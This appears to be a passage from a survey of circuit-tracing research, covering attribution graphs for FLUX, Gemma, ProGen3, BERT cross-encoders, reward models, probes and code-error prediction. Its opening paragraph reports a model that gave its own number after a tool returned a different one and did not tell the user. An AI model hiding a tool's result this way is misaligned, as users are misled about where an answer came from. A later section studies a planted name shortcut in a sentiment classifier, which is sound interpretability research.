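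A model reported 491 after calling a tool that had returned a different number. An attribution graph built from sparse autoencoder features showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the call, which suggests that the model had already worked out its own answer. When it wrote its reply, it attended to both results, but more strongly to its own. This accounts for the 491, which someone who could see the tool's output might mistake for a copying error. It doesn't explain why the model didn't tell the user about the tool's result. A user who couldn't see that result would assume that 491 came from the tool.

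## Image generators and models that read images

Every graph described so far explains the score of a candidate next token. Image generators don't produce these scores, so researchers have to choose something else for the graph to explain. Models that read images and write text do produce them, but many of their features respond to pictures, and these are harder to label than features that respond to words.

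### How a diffusion transformer makes an image

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of several steps until an image remains. FLUX.1[schnell], an open model from Black Forest Labs, takes four steps. It works on a compressed version of the image, divided into patches, and each patch has its own residual stream vector, as each token does in a language model. At every step, the same transformer reads the noisy patches, the prompt and the step number, and its output determines the cleaner patches for the next step. Each step revises the whole image, whereas a language model only adds tokens to the end of its text. After the last step, a separate decoder turns the patches into pixels.

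### Rebuilding the graph for FLUX

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapted attribution graphs to this model. The model's first 19 layers process the prompt and the image in two streams, which have separate MLPs and interact only through attention. The researchers trained a per-layer transcoder for each stream in the first 16 of these layers, 32 in total. They left out the 38 later layers that process both streams together, because these would have needed 38 more transcoders.

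An MLP layer in FLUX doesn't receive the step number directly, but its typical inputs change from step to step. Each transcoder therefore adjusts its input $x$ to the step $t$ before looking for features:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \odot (1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. If the scale is 0.5 and the shift is −1, an input of 4 becomes 4 × (1 + 0.5) − 1 = 5. The researchers retrained some transcoders without this design. It made little difference in the image stream. In the text stream, the layer-6 transcoder had about twice the error without it, and the layer-12 transcoder needed 109 active features instead of 23 to reach the same error.

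As with text models, the local replacement model adds errors back and freezes attention patterns, but it holds for only one prompt at one denoising step. Edges can connect the image and text streams because image patches and words can attend to each other.

In place of a logit, the target is the input to a single feature before its threshold, such as a "cat eyes" feature at one image patch. This input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, errors and embeddings, plus a constant. For a source feature with activation $a_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$, the contribution is

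$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, (m \odot d_s)^\top g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the target's encoder vector after a backward pass to the layer where the source writes. The vector $m$ is a gate that FLUX uses to scale the MLP layer's output, and it is constant within a graph. The target can be a feature below its threshold, so researchers can also ask what kept it inactive.

An image has 1,024 patches, and a feature counts as a separate node at each one. Mazur and colleagues trace back from at most 1,000 nodes, which takes about 40 minutes on one H100, but a typical graph for an image feature still has about 10,000 nodes. They then merge the copies of each feature by summing their edges. If a feature contributes 3 at one patch and −2 at another, the merged edge is 1, which hides most of the interaction. To compensate, they keep a map of where each feature was active.

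For targets in the text stream, features supplied an average of 84% of the input to be explained. For image targets, they supplied only 46%, and error nodes supplied another 30%. Some of that error comes from the transcoders, and some from features the researchers didn't trace further.

### Words matter early

Mazur and colleagues computed graphs for 20 image features at each of the four steps. Sources in the text stream accounted for 89.9% of the total edge weight at the first step and 5.4% at the last. This drop is a useful check on the graphs because it agrees with earlier research that found, without using circuits, that diffusion models rely on the prompt mostly at the start.

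An intervention supported this finding. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it. The same shift away from text sources appeared in FLUX.1[dev], a related model that takes 50 steps. The shift was weaker in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where text sources still accounted for 36% of the edge weight at the last step measured.

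### What the interventions changed

The researchers looked at roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs to find their case studies. They say they kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. In ten experiments, annotators compared images with and without an intervention but did not know which intervention it was. Five of these experiments had only one annotator.

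FLUX often draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. In the graph for a "red" image feature, text features that associate stop signs with red raise its input, features for "white" lower it, and the first group wins. To test whether the graph helps to correct this, the researchers suppressed the "red" feature along with three others, which they chose in different ways. Across eight prompts with 30 images each, the results were:

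| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| "Red" only | 56.2% | 0% |
| "Red" and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| "Red" and the three most distinctive compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| "Red" and the three most often active alongside it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| "Red" and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

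Choosing features with the graph worked better than choosing features that are often active alongside "red", but the difference in colour was not statistically significant. The graph's clearer advantage was that it destroyed fewer objects, but this advantage shrank and was no longer significant when a vision-language model labelled the same images. The graph's lead was larger in the other two image generators, where only the vision-language model labelled the images.

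Another graph contained a text feature that was active on "dog" and had negative edges to cat features. Mazur and colleagues suspected that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. Suppressing the dog features alone turned the dog into a cat in 2.8% of images, and reversing the suspected suppressor alone never did. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1%. This shows that the feature can affect the outcome, but not that it normally keeps cats out. The researchers multiplied its activation by −30, which turns its negative edges into strong positive ones, so the intervention pushed towards a cat instead of only removing the suppression. They also changed how strongly they suppressed the dog features between conditions, and they accept that the comparison doesn't isolate the suppressor.

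The study typically uses factors this large. Its colour experiment used −80, whereas Ameisen and colleagues needed −5 in the acronym example. The range of factors that work can also be narrow. On prompts such as "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", reversing the "left" features and strengthening the "right" ones by a factor of 10 moved the red object to the right in 85% of images. A factor of 30 degraded 59 of 80 images beyond recognition.

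A graph can also help find a better feature to intervene on. One feature responded to reflections in water and mirrors, and its graph traced mainly to a similar feature one layer earlier. In cases where suppression weakened or removed the reflection, the reflecting surface stayed intact 86.4% of the time for the earlier feature, but only 37.5% for the later one. Suppressing two features with little influence in the graph left all 85 test images unchanged. This control matters because every intervention also runs the feature's MLP layer through its transcoder, which could have changed the image by itself.

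An image generator can represent part of a prompt internally but fail to use it. Given "a room without a cat", FLUX usually draws a cat, although text features for emptiness are active. Strengthening these features raised the share of images without a cat from 8.75% to 12.5%, while suppressing the "cat" features removed the cat every time.

Labels can be misleading in a similar way. When prompts asked for five objects, the model drew 5.31 on average. Strengthening the features for "five" raised the average to 6.44, so they seem to increase the count rather than set it to five.

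### Removing features one at a time

The case studies test chosen hypotheses with strong interventions on several features. Mazur and colleagues also ran a broader test in the original model, using 86 graphs. For each graph, they took the 30 features with the most influence on other features and removed them one at a time, each at a single position. They then measured how much each removal changed the inputs to the other 29 features and compared the changes with the influence the graph predicted.

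| Target of the graph | Graphs | Average Spearman correlation | Average Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image feature | 51 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Text feature | 35 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Pearson correlation depends more than Spearman correlation on the few strongest effects, so the graphs predicted those effects fairly well. Among weaker effects, pairs with the same predicted influence could differ tenfold or more in actual effect. Spearman correlations for individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90.

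The image result is close to the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues reported for a language model, although the details of the tests differ. In both tests, the researchers ignored the signs of the effects. The text graphs ranked effects less accurately even though features accounted for far more of their targets' inputs, so a more complete graph isn't necessarily more faithful.

The researchers caution that the 86 targets come from the case studies and are not an independent sample. They did not pick the pairs of features within each graph by hand, so the correlations are more informative than a set of successful examples. But graphs for randomly chosen features might do worse.

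### A language model that reads images

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studies Gemma-3-4b-it, an open Google model that takes images and text and writes text. A separate vision encoder divides each image into 4,096 patches and condenses them into 256 image tokens, which enter the language model alongside the words. The graph can still start from a logit, but on the image side it ends at the image tokens, so it doesn't explain what happened in the encoder.

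The researchers trained a per-layer transcoder for each of the model's 34 MLP layers on three kinds of data:

| Data | Examples |
|---|---|
| Text passages of 2,048 tokens | 144,000 |
| ImageNet photographs with captions | 144,000 |
| Images with questions and answers, from a collection called Cauldron | 72,000 |

Transcoders trained on this mixture had lower error in every layer than ones trained on text alone. But the researchers tested each set on the kind of data it was trained on, so the comparison doesn't show how well text-only transcoders would handle images.

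Computing a graph took about 20 minutes on an H100, while finding examples to label its roughly 1,000 features took about 20 hours. Image tokens are harder to interpret than words because they don't correspond to obvious parts of the picture. Yang and colleagues used the encoder's attention to estimate which regions each token represented, though these maps were often unclear. They also collected 20 to 100 pictures related to each image they traced. Thirty pictures of sea otters, for instance, made the features in a sea otter graph much easier to interpret. Using related pictures could also bias the labels, because a feature for wet fur might look like a sea otter feature if most of the examples are sea otters.

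Human experts then grouped the features and decided what each group did. The resulting circuits include:

- **Mars.** For a picture of Mars, general "planet" features lead to a feature for both the planet's appearance and its name. Features for rockets and space shuttles are active too, although the picture contains neither.
- **Sea otter.** The picture activates a feature for sea lions, which look similar, and another for animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins.
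- **Six fingers.** Shown a hand with six fingers, the model answers "5". Features for the look of a hand lead to features for five, and the researchers found no feature for six.
- **Addition.** For a picture of a simple sum, the graph contains features for numerals, for groups of three objects and for mathematical operations.

The six-finger graph suggests that the model recalls how many fingers a hand usually has instead of counting them. Yang and colleagues suspect that the encoder's signal for the extra finger is too weak, but they can't rule out that the model doesn't use it. The missing "six" feature doesn't settle this, because the transcoder may not have learned one. In the addition example, they couldn't tell which features did the calculation and which represented its result.

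Their clearest intervention resembles the swap of Texas for California. Given a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", they suppressed the Mars features in the middle layers and activated Earth features from another graph. The later features and the answer then switched to Earth. But they ran all interventions on the replacement model, so the result is only weak evidence about the original model. They also judged the results by inspection, and say the amount of human work involved makes quantitative evaluation difficult.

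### Protein generators

Protein language models treat a protein as a string of amino acids, and some generate proteins one amino acid at a time. In *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models*, Tsui, Deinzer and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on ProGen3, a generator with 112 million parameters. ProGen3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so they trained each CLT layer to reproduce the experts' combined output. The graphs therefore can't show how the model routed its input between experts.

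In one test, the models completed real proteins from the first 80% of their sequence, and ProGen3 scored how likely each completion was. The average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 2.00 for ProGen3's own completions, 2.50 with the CLT and 2.57 with per-layer transcoders. The CLT's lead is small, and both replacements benefited from using the original model's attention outputs. The two kinds of transcoder performed about equally at filling a gap in a protein.

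One circuit concerns kinases, enzymes with a characteristic sequence of three amino acids, written HRD. When the model is about to produce the D, early features detect R, a later one detects the surrounding region of the protein, and one near the end detects the D in HRD. This matches known biology, but the features were labelled by comparing them with known biology.

Tsui and colleagues tried to steer ProGen3's generation with circuits it uses to score proteins, but the new sequences scored no better than unsteered ones. Both sets were too repetitive to pass the quality filter, so the problem may be the small generator rather than the circuits. Steering had worked better in ESM2, a protein model that fills in hidden amino acids and isn't built to generate whole sequences. For ESM2, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues replaced the logit with the output of a trained probe (*Protein Circuit Tracing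 via Cross-layer Transcoders*, 2026). They evaluated the resulting proteins with another trained network, not a laboratory test.

### What carried over and what changed

All three studies kept the transcoders, the frozen attention and the edge calculations. The FLUX and Gemma studies also kept the usual pruning thresholds, though Mazur and colleagues had to apply the thresholds to each stream separately because pruning by a single ranking could have removed whole parts of one stream.

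| | FLUX.1[schnell] | Gemma-3-4b-it | ProGen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of the graph | The input to one feature | Logits for words | Logits for amino acids |
| Transcoders | Adjusted to the denoising step, one per layer and stream | Trained on images as well as text | One set of features for all the experts in a layer |
| Labelling | Image regions and prompt words | Attention maps and related pictures | Known protein sequences and structures |

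The most consequential change is the graph's target. A language model's graph starts from a token the model produced. For FLUX, researchers must first find a feature that represents what they want to explain, and the graph then explains that feature at one patch and one step rather than the finished image.

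## Circuits in models that classify or rank text

A model that classifies or ranks text produces a single label or score for each input, so the output a circuit should explain is obvious, unlike in an image generator.

Many of these models are encoders such as BERT, which read a whole text at once. A BERT classifier adds a special classification token to the start of the text, and a small network called the classification head turns the final vector at that token into a score. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, give the head as

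$$z = w_2 \cdot \tanh(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where $x$ is the final vector and the other symbols are learned weights. A logit in a generative model is close to a plain sum of what each component wrote to the residual stream. Here the tanh sits between the stream and the score, so the contributions no longer simply add up. BERT also normalises the stream itself after every addition, which means that later layers rescale everything earlier layers wrote.

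Encoders also differ from generative models in how they use attention. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* that an encoder receives the complete text, so every position can attend to every other. A generative model can attend only backwards, so its activations at "capital" are the same in the Dallas and Oakland prompts, and patching between them can't detect the word's role. In an encoder, "capital" could attend forwards to the city, so its activations would differ between the two prompts.

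The third difference is that a classifier has no later outputs to plan for. One explanation of the score covers everything the model does with that input, whereas a 50-token reply would need 50 attribution graphs.

### A cross-encoder that resembles BM25

The most complete circuit for a model that classifies or ranks text comes from work on search. Search systems often collect candidate documents with a method that takes little compute, then reorder them with a cross-encoder, which processes the query and one document together and scores how well the document answers the query.

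A standard cheap method is BM25, a formula that people designed by hand. For a query with words $q_i$ and a document $d$, the score is

$$\sum_i \text{IDF}(q_i)\, \frac{f_i\,(k+1)}{f_i + k\left(1 - b + b\,|d|/\bar{L}\right)}$$

Here $f_i$ is how often the word occurs in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length and $\bar{L}$ is the average length. IDF (inverse document frequency) is higher for rarer words. The constant $k$ controls saturation, the diminishing value of repetition, and $b$ controls the penalty for length. In a document of average length with $k = 1$, the fraction is 1 for one occurrence, 1.33 for two and 1.82 for ten. BM25 counts only exact matches, so the word "car" in a document doesn't raise its score for the query "automobile".

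Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, studied a 12-layer cross-encoder based on MiniLM, a small relative of BERT. They made pairs of documents that differed in one respect. For a query containing "Quebec", for example, they added another "Quebec" to the end of the document, or a related word such as "Toronto". They then used path patching, the method behind the indirect-object circuit, to trace how the extra word raised the score. Working backwards from the score, they found three groups of heads (counting layers from 0):

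| Heads | Layers | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| 13 matching heads | 0–8 | Attend to document words that are the same as a query word or similar to it |
| 2 query-representation heads | 8 and 9 | Spread information about the rarer query words to all the query words |
| 4 scoring heads | 10 | Carry the match information from the query words to the classification token |

The matching heads replace BM25's word count with one weighted by word similarity. Their attention weights had an average correlation of 0.50 with the similarity between query and document words, compared with 0.13 for other heads. When Lu and colleagues fixed these 13 heads at their average outputs, the mean score for documents with an extra query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4.

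For most matching heads, attention to a query word rose sharply at its first occurrence and only slightly at later ones, as saturation requires. The evidence on length is weaker, because adding irrelevant sentences increased the heads' attention while the relevance score fell. Lu and colleagues suppose that the model later separates the two signals, but they don't show how.

Three of the four scoring heads attend more to rarer query words, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.88, while the fourth mostly attends to common ones. All four heads mattered almost equally for exact matches and for related words.

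The model also needs a measure of how rare each word is. Lu and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the embedding matrix and found that each token's value in the largest component had a correlation of −0.71 with its inverse document frequency (IDF), which is higher for rarer words. To test whether the model uses this component, they took queries such as "computer science department number" and a document that only repeated "computer". Editing the component to make "computer" look rarer raised the document's score over most of the range they tried, and making it look more common lowered the score.

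### Rebuilding the score

Lu and colleagues then tried to predict the cross-encoder's scores from these pieces alone. For each query word they used three quantities:

$$-U(q_i), \qquad M(q_i, d), \qquad -U(q_i)\, M(q_i, d)$$

$U$ is the word's value in the largest embedding component, with the sign reversed so that rare words score high. $M$ is a weighted sum of the attention from the word to the document in the 13 matching heads. The third quantity is rarity multiplied by the amount of matching, as in BM25.

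A linear regression on these quantities predicted scores for new query–document pairs with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.42 for BM25. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 12 other search datasets, fitting a separate regression for each query length. The median correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.46 for BM25 and about zero for random features.

A correlation of 0.84 corresponds to about 71% of the variation in scores, which is a lot for such a simple formula. But the regression takes its attention weights from the cross-encoder, so it was likely to track the model better than BM25 could. The result shows that these signals contain most of the information behind the score. It is less certain that the scoring heads multiply rarity by matching, and a fit without the third quantity would test that more directly. The reconstruction also ranked somewhat less well than the cross-encoder,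 averaging 0.45 compared with 0.51 on a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect.

The study didn't analyse the MLP layers, which may account for some of the unexplained variation. Lu and colleagues also accept that the model might implement a different formula with similar components.

### Other rankers

Vast and colleagues doubted that findings from one model would generalise, so they examined three BERT cross-encoders, one of them based on MiniLM, with 33 million to 340 million parameters. They used datasets similar to the models' training data and datasets from other fields, such as medicine and finance. Path patching would have been too slow at this scale, so they used gradients, removed components, and compared attention for relevant and irrelevant passages.

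Their findings broadly agree with the BM25 circuit. Information flows in both directions between the query and the document for most of the layers. Relevance information collects at the query words and reaches the classification token only in the last few layers. Before that, the classification token seems to do very little. This sequence held on both familiar and unfamiliar data, although some components mattered only on unfamiliar data, especially in the larger models.

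The findings agree less on where matching by meaning happens. In the three models, heads in the early and middle layers matched identical words, and heads in the last layers matched words by meaning. Lu and colleagues had found the same early heads responding to both kinds of match. The tests differ, since appending "Toronto" to a sentence about Quebec involves two words with similar embeddings, while real passages can match a query in subtler ways that depend on context.

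Unlike the two larger models, MiniLM seemed to rely on signs that a document is *not* relevant. This could still fit a BM25-like circuit, because a missing match is evidence against a document, but the difference between the models makes MiniLM's circuit a poor guide to how BERT rankers work in general.

Bi-encoders are a second kind of ranker. They turn the query and the document into vectors separately and compare the two, usually with a dot product, so no head can attend from a query word to a document word. Parry, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MechIR*, patched the heads of a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder after adding query words to documents. Several heads in the cross-encoder responded consistently, most of them in the final layers. In the bi-encoder, the effect was spread across many heads and none stood out. The experiment was a demonstration of their software on one model of each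 kind, so the result is only suggestive. Earlier work had found particular heads in a bi-encoder that detect repeated words.

Path patching works on bi-encoders. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) uses it to trace how gendered words affect a relevance score. The researchers let the MLP layers recompute after each patch, so a path from one head to another could pass through them. Lu and colleagues froze everything except the receiving component, which isolates direct connections but misses indirect ones that run through an MLP layer.

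### Grammar, sentiment and rewards

The main evidence on how BERT handles grammar is observational. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) examined the model's 144 attention heads and found that a classifier given only their attention maps could recover much of a sentence's grammatical structure. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and Bordia, 2019) found heads that track particular grammatical relations, but none that parses whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline. Attention maps don't show whether BERT uses the information these heads copy.

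Tools exist for finding circuits in models that classify or rank text. Hsu and colleagues' method splits each activation into the part that comes from a chosen component and a remainder, then carries both through the rest of the network. It works on encoders as well as generative models and runs in seconds. However, they evaluated it only on three standard tasks for generative models, including the indirect-object task.

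Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, describe a circuit for sentiment classification in a classifier built from GPT-2. They trained the model to label film reviews A (negative) or B (positive), using only the logits of those two tokens. In about 0.3% of the training reviews, they inserted an actor's name that always appeared with the same label. The model learned this shortcut, and its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when they inserted the name paired with negative reviews.

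Path patching traced the effect to a few late heads, which the researchers call label heads. An early MLP layer adds information at the actor's name, and the label heads carry it to the last position, where it favours one label. The name alone therefore partly determines the model's answer. To test the circuit, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on reviews with a neutral name but gave the circuit its activations from the "bad" name. This reproduced 11.0 of the 19.5 percentage points of accuracy lost on positive reviews, and 11.4 of the 16.6 points gained on negative ones. A good part of the shortcut must therefore run through other components.

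Reward models score how much people would prefer a reply, and developers use those scores to train language models. The final step is simpler than BERT's:

$$r = w_r \cdot h + b_r$$

where $h$ is the final vector. The score is therefore a sum of direct contributions, one per component, once the normalisation is fixed. Pairs of preferred and rejected replies also provide ready-made inputs for patching. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, used both facts to study two reward models with about 8 billion parameters each.

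Direct contribution and patching gave different rankings of the components. The last MLP layer was among the ten most important components by direct contribution for at least 192 of every 200 pairs. For one pair about helpfulness, it contributed 5.6 to the score, but patching it had almost no effect, while patching the first MLP layer changed the score by 30.3. Across three pairs per model, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other.

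Nadaf concludes that contributions can't replace causal tests. This is sound advice, but six pairs is a small sample, and direct contributions and patching measure different things. A direct contribution leaves out everything a component does through later layers, which is nearly all of the first layer's effect. Patching that layer across a whole reply is also close to replacing the text. Attribution graphs count indirect paths, so this result doesn't show that they would fail on reward models. The patches are also hard to interpret because two replies usually differ in many ways at once, unlike two sentences that differ by the word "Quebec". Nadaf's library ranks components but doesn't trace the connections between them, so reward models still lack a circuit comparable to the cross-encoder's.

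Image classifiers also have circuits of features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces these circuits back from the logit of the predicted class. Their average faithfulness scores were 82% to 94% in three models.

### When a generator is scored as a classifier

Many well-known circuits in generative models explain a choice between two tokens that the researchers picked in advance. The indirect-object study compared two names. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) compared two forms of a verb, scoring a circuit in Gemma 2B by the difference between their logits.

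Testing only whether a model prefers "have" or "has" treats the generator as a two-way classifier, so the resulting circuit explains only the choice between those words. The circuit omits a head that raises the scores of both words equally, even if the model would have predicted an adverb without that head. An attribution graph would include the head's contribution, because the graph compares each token with the whole vocabulary.

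In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) describe a sentiment task for GPT-2 as binary classification. They gave the model short prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is" and compared the logits of positive and negative words. The circuit they found has nine attention heads. Some read the sentiment directly from the adjective and verb. Others first gather it at the final "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own, where later heads read it.

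The researchers compare these tokens, where the model gathers sentiment, to BERT's classification token. In a larger model classifying real film reviews, removing the sentiment direction from the residual stream eliminated 76% of the accuracy above chance, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36%. A generative model can therefore develop something like a classification token without anyone adding one, although the function is spread across punctuation and nouns.

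Another approach attaches a separate classifier to the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025) trained a linear probe on the model's final layer to detect sentiment, then patched earlier layers and measured the change in the probe's output. The results explain the probe's behaviour, since GPT-2 itself never outputs a label.

### An attribution graph for a probe

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues combined this idea with attribution graphs to explain concepts that a model represents but doesn't express. For example, a model might read a report that quotes an abusive message and continue with the harmless word "removed". A graph for "removed" wouldn't necessarily show how the model recognised the abuse.

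Their method keeps the cross-layer transcoder and the usual graph but replaces the logit with a probe's score:

$$S(x_\ell) = \theta \cdot x_\ell$$

where $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at one layer and token position, and $\theta$ is the direction that the probe learned. The graph then shows which features pushed the stream in that direction on this prompt. Palit and colleagues built such graphs for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, choosing for each concept the layer where the score rose most steeply.

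They also built an ordinary graph for the next token on each prompt, then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two graphs or in both. In Gemma 2 2B, the results for two of the concepts were:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Token changed | Truthfulness score | Token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
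| Only in the token graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and choosing a word depend on separate circuits. The toxicity results support a partial separation. But features that appear only in the token graph have, by construction, little influence on the probe, so it isn't surprising that removing them doesn't change its score. The results in the last row also complicate the claim. Removing the shared features lowered both scores more than removing the probe's own features did, and for truthfulness it removed nearly all of the score. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe had no effect on its score.

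The graphs may be more useful for checking what a probe has learned, which its accuracy alone doesn't show. One feature in the truthfulness graphs responds to the names of cities and countries, which fits a dataset whose false statements include wrong capitals. Another responds to names in academic settings, and the researchers consider it specific to the dataset. The most informative sentiment feature was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it probably detects that the text is a review.

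The shape of the graphs also predicted how accurate a probe was. Palit and colleagues summarised the graphs for each concept and layer with 35 statistics, such as how concentrated influence is in a few nodes. Predictions from these statistics had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the probes' measured accuracy, compared with 0.08 for predictions from the layer alone. The study covered only four concepts, so it is unclear whether this would hold for others.

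Unlike a classification head's score, a probe's score is not part of the model's output or computation. A graph of the probe's score therefore explains how a layer comes to contain information, but not whether the model uses that information.

### Comparing the two traditions

Attribution graphs follow a fairly standard recipe, which *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for instance, uses with only a slightly different pruning threshold. Work on classifiers and rankers is more varied, but path patching is its most developed method. The usual practice in each tradition looks like this:

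| | Attribution graphs of generative models | Circuits in classifiers and rankers |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Logits of candidate next tokens, or occasionally a feature or probe | The model's label or score |
| Unit | Transcoder features | Attention heads, sometimes MLP layers |
| Paired prompts | Not needed to build the graph | Needed for patching |
| Scope | One prompt | A task, averaged over many inputs |
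| Attention | Frozen, and explained separately if at all | Often the main part of the explanation |
| Test of success | Interventions on features, and the share of influence traced to the prompt | Effects of patching or removing heads, and how well the circuit reproduces the score |

Most of these differences come from habit. Researchers have used cross-layer transcoders to trace circuits in ESM2, a protein model that fills in hidden amino acids, so the method isn't limited to models that generate one token at a time.

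In the BM25 circuit, the attention weights of the matching heads serve as the count of matching words. An attribution graph of the same cross-encoder would hold those weights fixed, so it would not explain how they arise, as the circuit does. It would need a method such as QK attribution to show why a query word attended to a similar word in the document.

No published study seems to have applied the same circuit method to an encoder and a generative model that are otherwise matched. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference between their circuits comes from the models and how much from the methods.

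The nearest comparison is between two generative models. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared ordinary language models with versions that other groups had retrained to fill in masked words using context from both sides. For two such pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, they scored edges with a form of attribution patching and compared each model's 1,000 highest-scoring edges, using only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly.

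On a task that requires combining numbers to reach a target, the important computation moved to much earlier layers. In one pair of models, its average layer fell from 16.5 to 4.8, and the two models shared only about 16 of their top 1,000 edges. On the indirect-object task, the average layer moved slightly later. Kong and colleagues say that the models largely preserve their old pathways on tasks like this one, but that seems to overstate the overlap, since the models shared only about 320 of the 1,000 edges in one pair and 160 in the other. Retraining changed the data and the objective as well as the direction of attention, so the study does not isolate which change moved the computation.

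*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, July 2025) introduced Ettin, a better-matched set of paired encoders and generative models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same size, training data and recipe, and differ only in the direction of attention and the training objective. Researchers could train both to classify the same reviews and run path patching on the same pairs of inputs, though any difference between the circuits could come from either the attention or the objective. The release also includes models switched to the other objective late in training, which might help to show how much of the original circuit remains after the switch.

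## Practical uses and the place of circuit tracing in current research

Researchers have mostly built attribution graphs to explain outputs. A few groups have used them for practical tasks, such as catching errors, which lets researchers compare the graphs with simpler tools. In one such comparison, the stop-sign experiment on FLUX, the graph had a small and uncertain advantage over choosing features that are often active together.

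### Predicting errors in generated code

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the shape of an attribution graph reveals that a model is writing faulty code. Gemma 2 2B wrote solutions to MBPP, a set of Python exercises, and to the same exercises in Java and C++. GPT-4o labelled each line as correct or incorrect.

The researchers computed a graph for every line with per-layer transcoders and reduced it to a list of statistics. These included the number of nodes, how densely they were connected, and whether a few nodes lay on most of the shortest paths. One statistic compares the edges that leave error nodes with the edges that leave features:

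$$\eta = \frac{\sum |w_{\text{from errors}}|}{\sum |w_{\text{from features}}|}$$

If the absolute edge weights total 30 for errors and 60 for features, the ratio is 0.5. A classifier built from decision trees learned to use these statistics to predict whether a line was wrong.

The researchers compared it with eight other methods. Five measured the model's confidence from its output, and three used its internal states. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random incorrect line as more suspicious than a random correct one, which is 50% for guessing.

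| | Python | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, graph classifier | 79.9% | 68.1% | 72.2% |
| AUROC, best other method | 51.4% | 57.5% | 59.1% |
| AUROC, best graph classifier trained on another language | 55.4% | 62.2% | 59.3% |
| Correct lines flagged when the graph classifier catches 95% of errors | 77.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The graphs clearly contain some information about errors, but a programmer using them to catch 95% of the faulty lines would also have to check about four in five of the correct ones.

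The graph classifier's lead over the other methods is hard to interpret because it was the only one trained on labelled lines. The comparison does not include a classifier trained directly on the model's activations or only on the text of each line, and either might have done as well. The labels also came from GPT-4o rather than from running the code, so the classifier learned to predict GPT-4o's judgements.

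He et al. conclude that errors have a universal structure across programming languages. The third row of the table gives only weak support for this. A classifier trained on Java did barely better than guessing when tested on Python, and about as well as the best other method on C++.

The classifier predicts errors but does not explain them, because its statistics leave out what the features represent. The researchers interpret a high value of $\eta$ as a sign that the model relies on opaque heuristics. But error nodes contain whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, so a high value could also mean that the line is unlike the transcoder's training data.

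The researchers had to read a graph to explain a particular error. When writing a binary search, the model wrote "high = mid" where it needed "high = mid - 1". If the list contains only 5 and the program is looking for 3, both ends of the search range stay at position 0 and the loop never ends. The graph led them to a middle-layer feature they labelled "greedy matching". When they set it to zero, the model wrote the correct line. This shows that the feature affected the line, but it is a single example, and they don't report whether suppressing other features would have had the same effect.

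*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* had already applied this approach to the reasoning steps a model writes out. According to He and colleagues, the two studies found a similar pattern, in which the graphs of correct steps form a dense group inside the wider spread of graphs of incorrect ones. Many mistakes therefore produce graphs much like those of correct steps, which helps to explain the high rate of false alarms.

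### Finding where an agent's memory failed

Some AI assistants keep notes between conversations. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* divides this process into three operations, each a separate run of the model. "Write" extracts facts from a conversation, "Manage" decides whether to add, update or delete a stored fact, or make no change, and "Read" answers questions from the stored facts. An error in any of the three can cause a wrong answer. In one example, the smallest Qwen-3 model replaced a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking.

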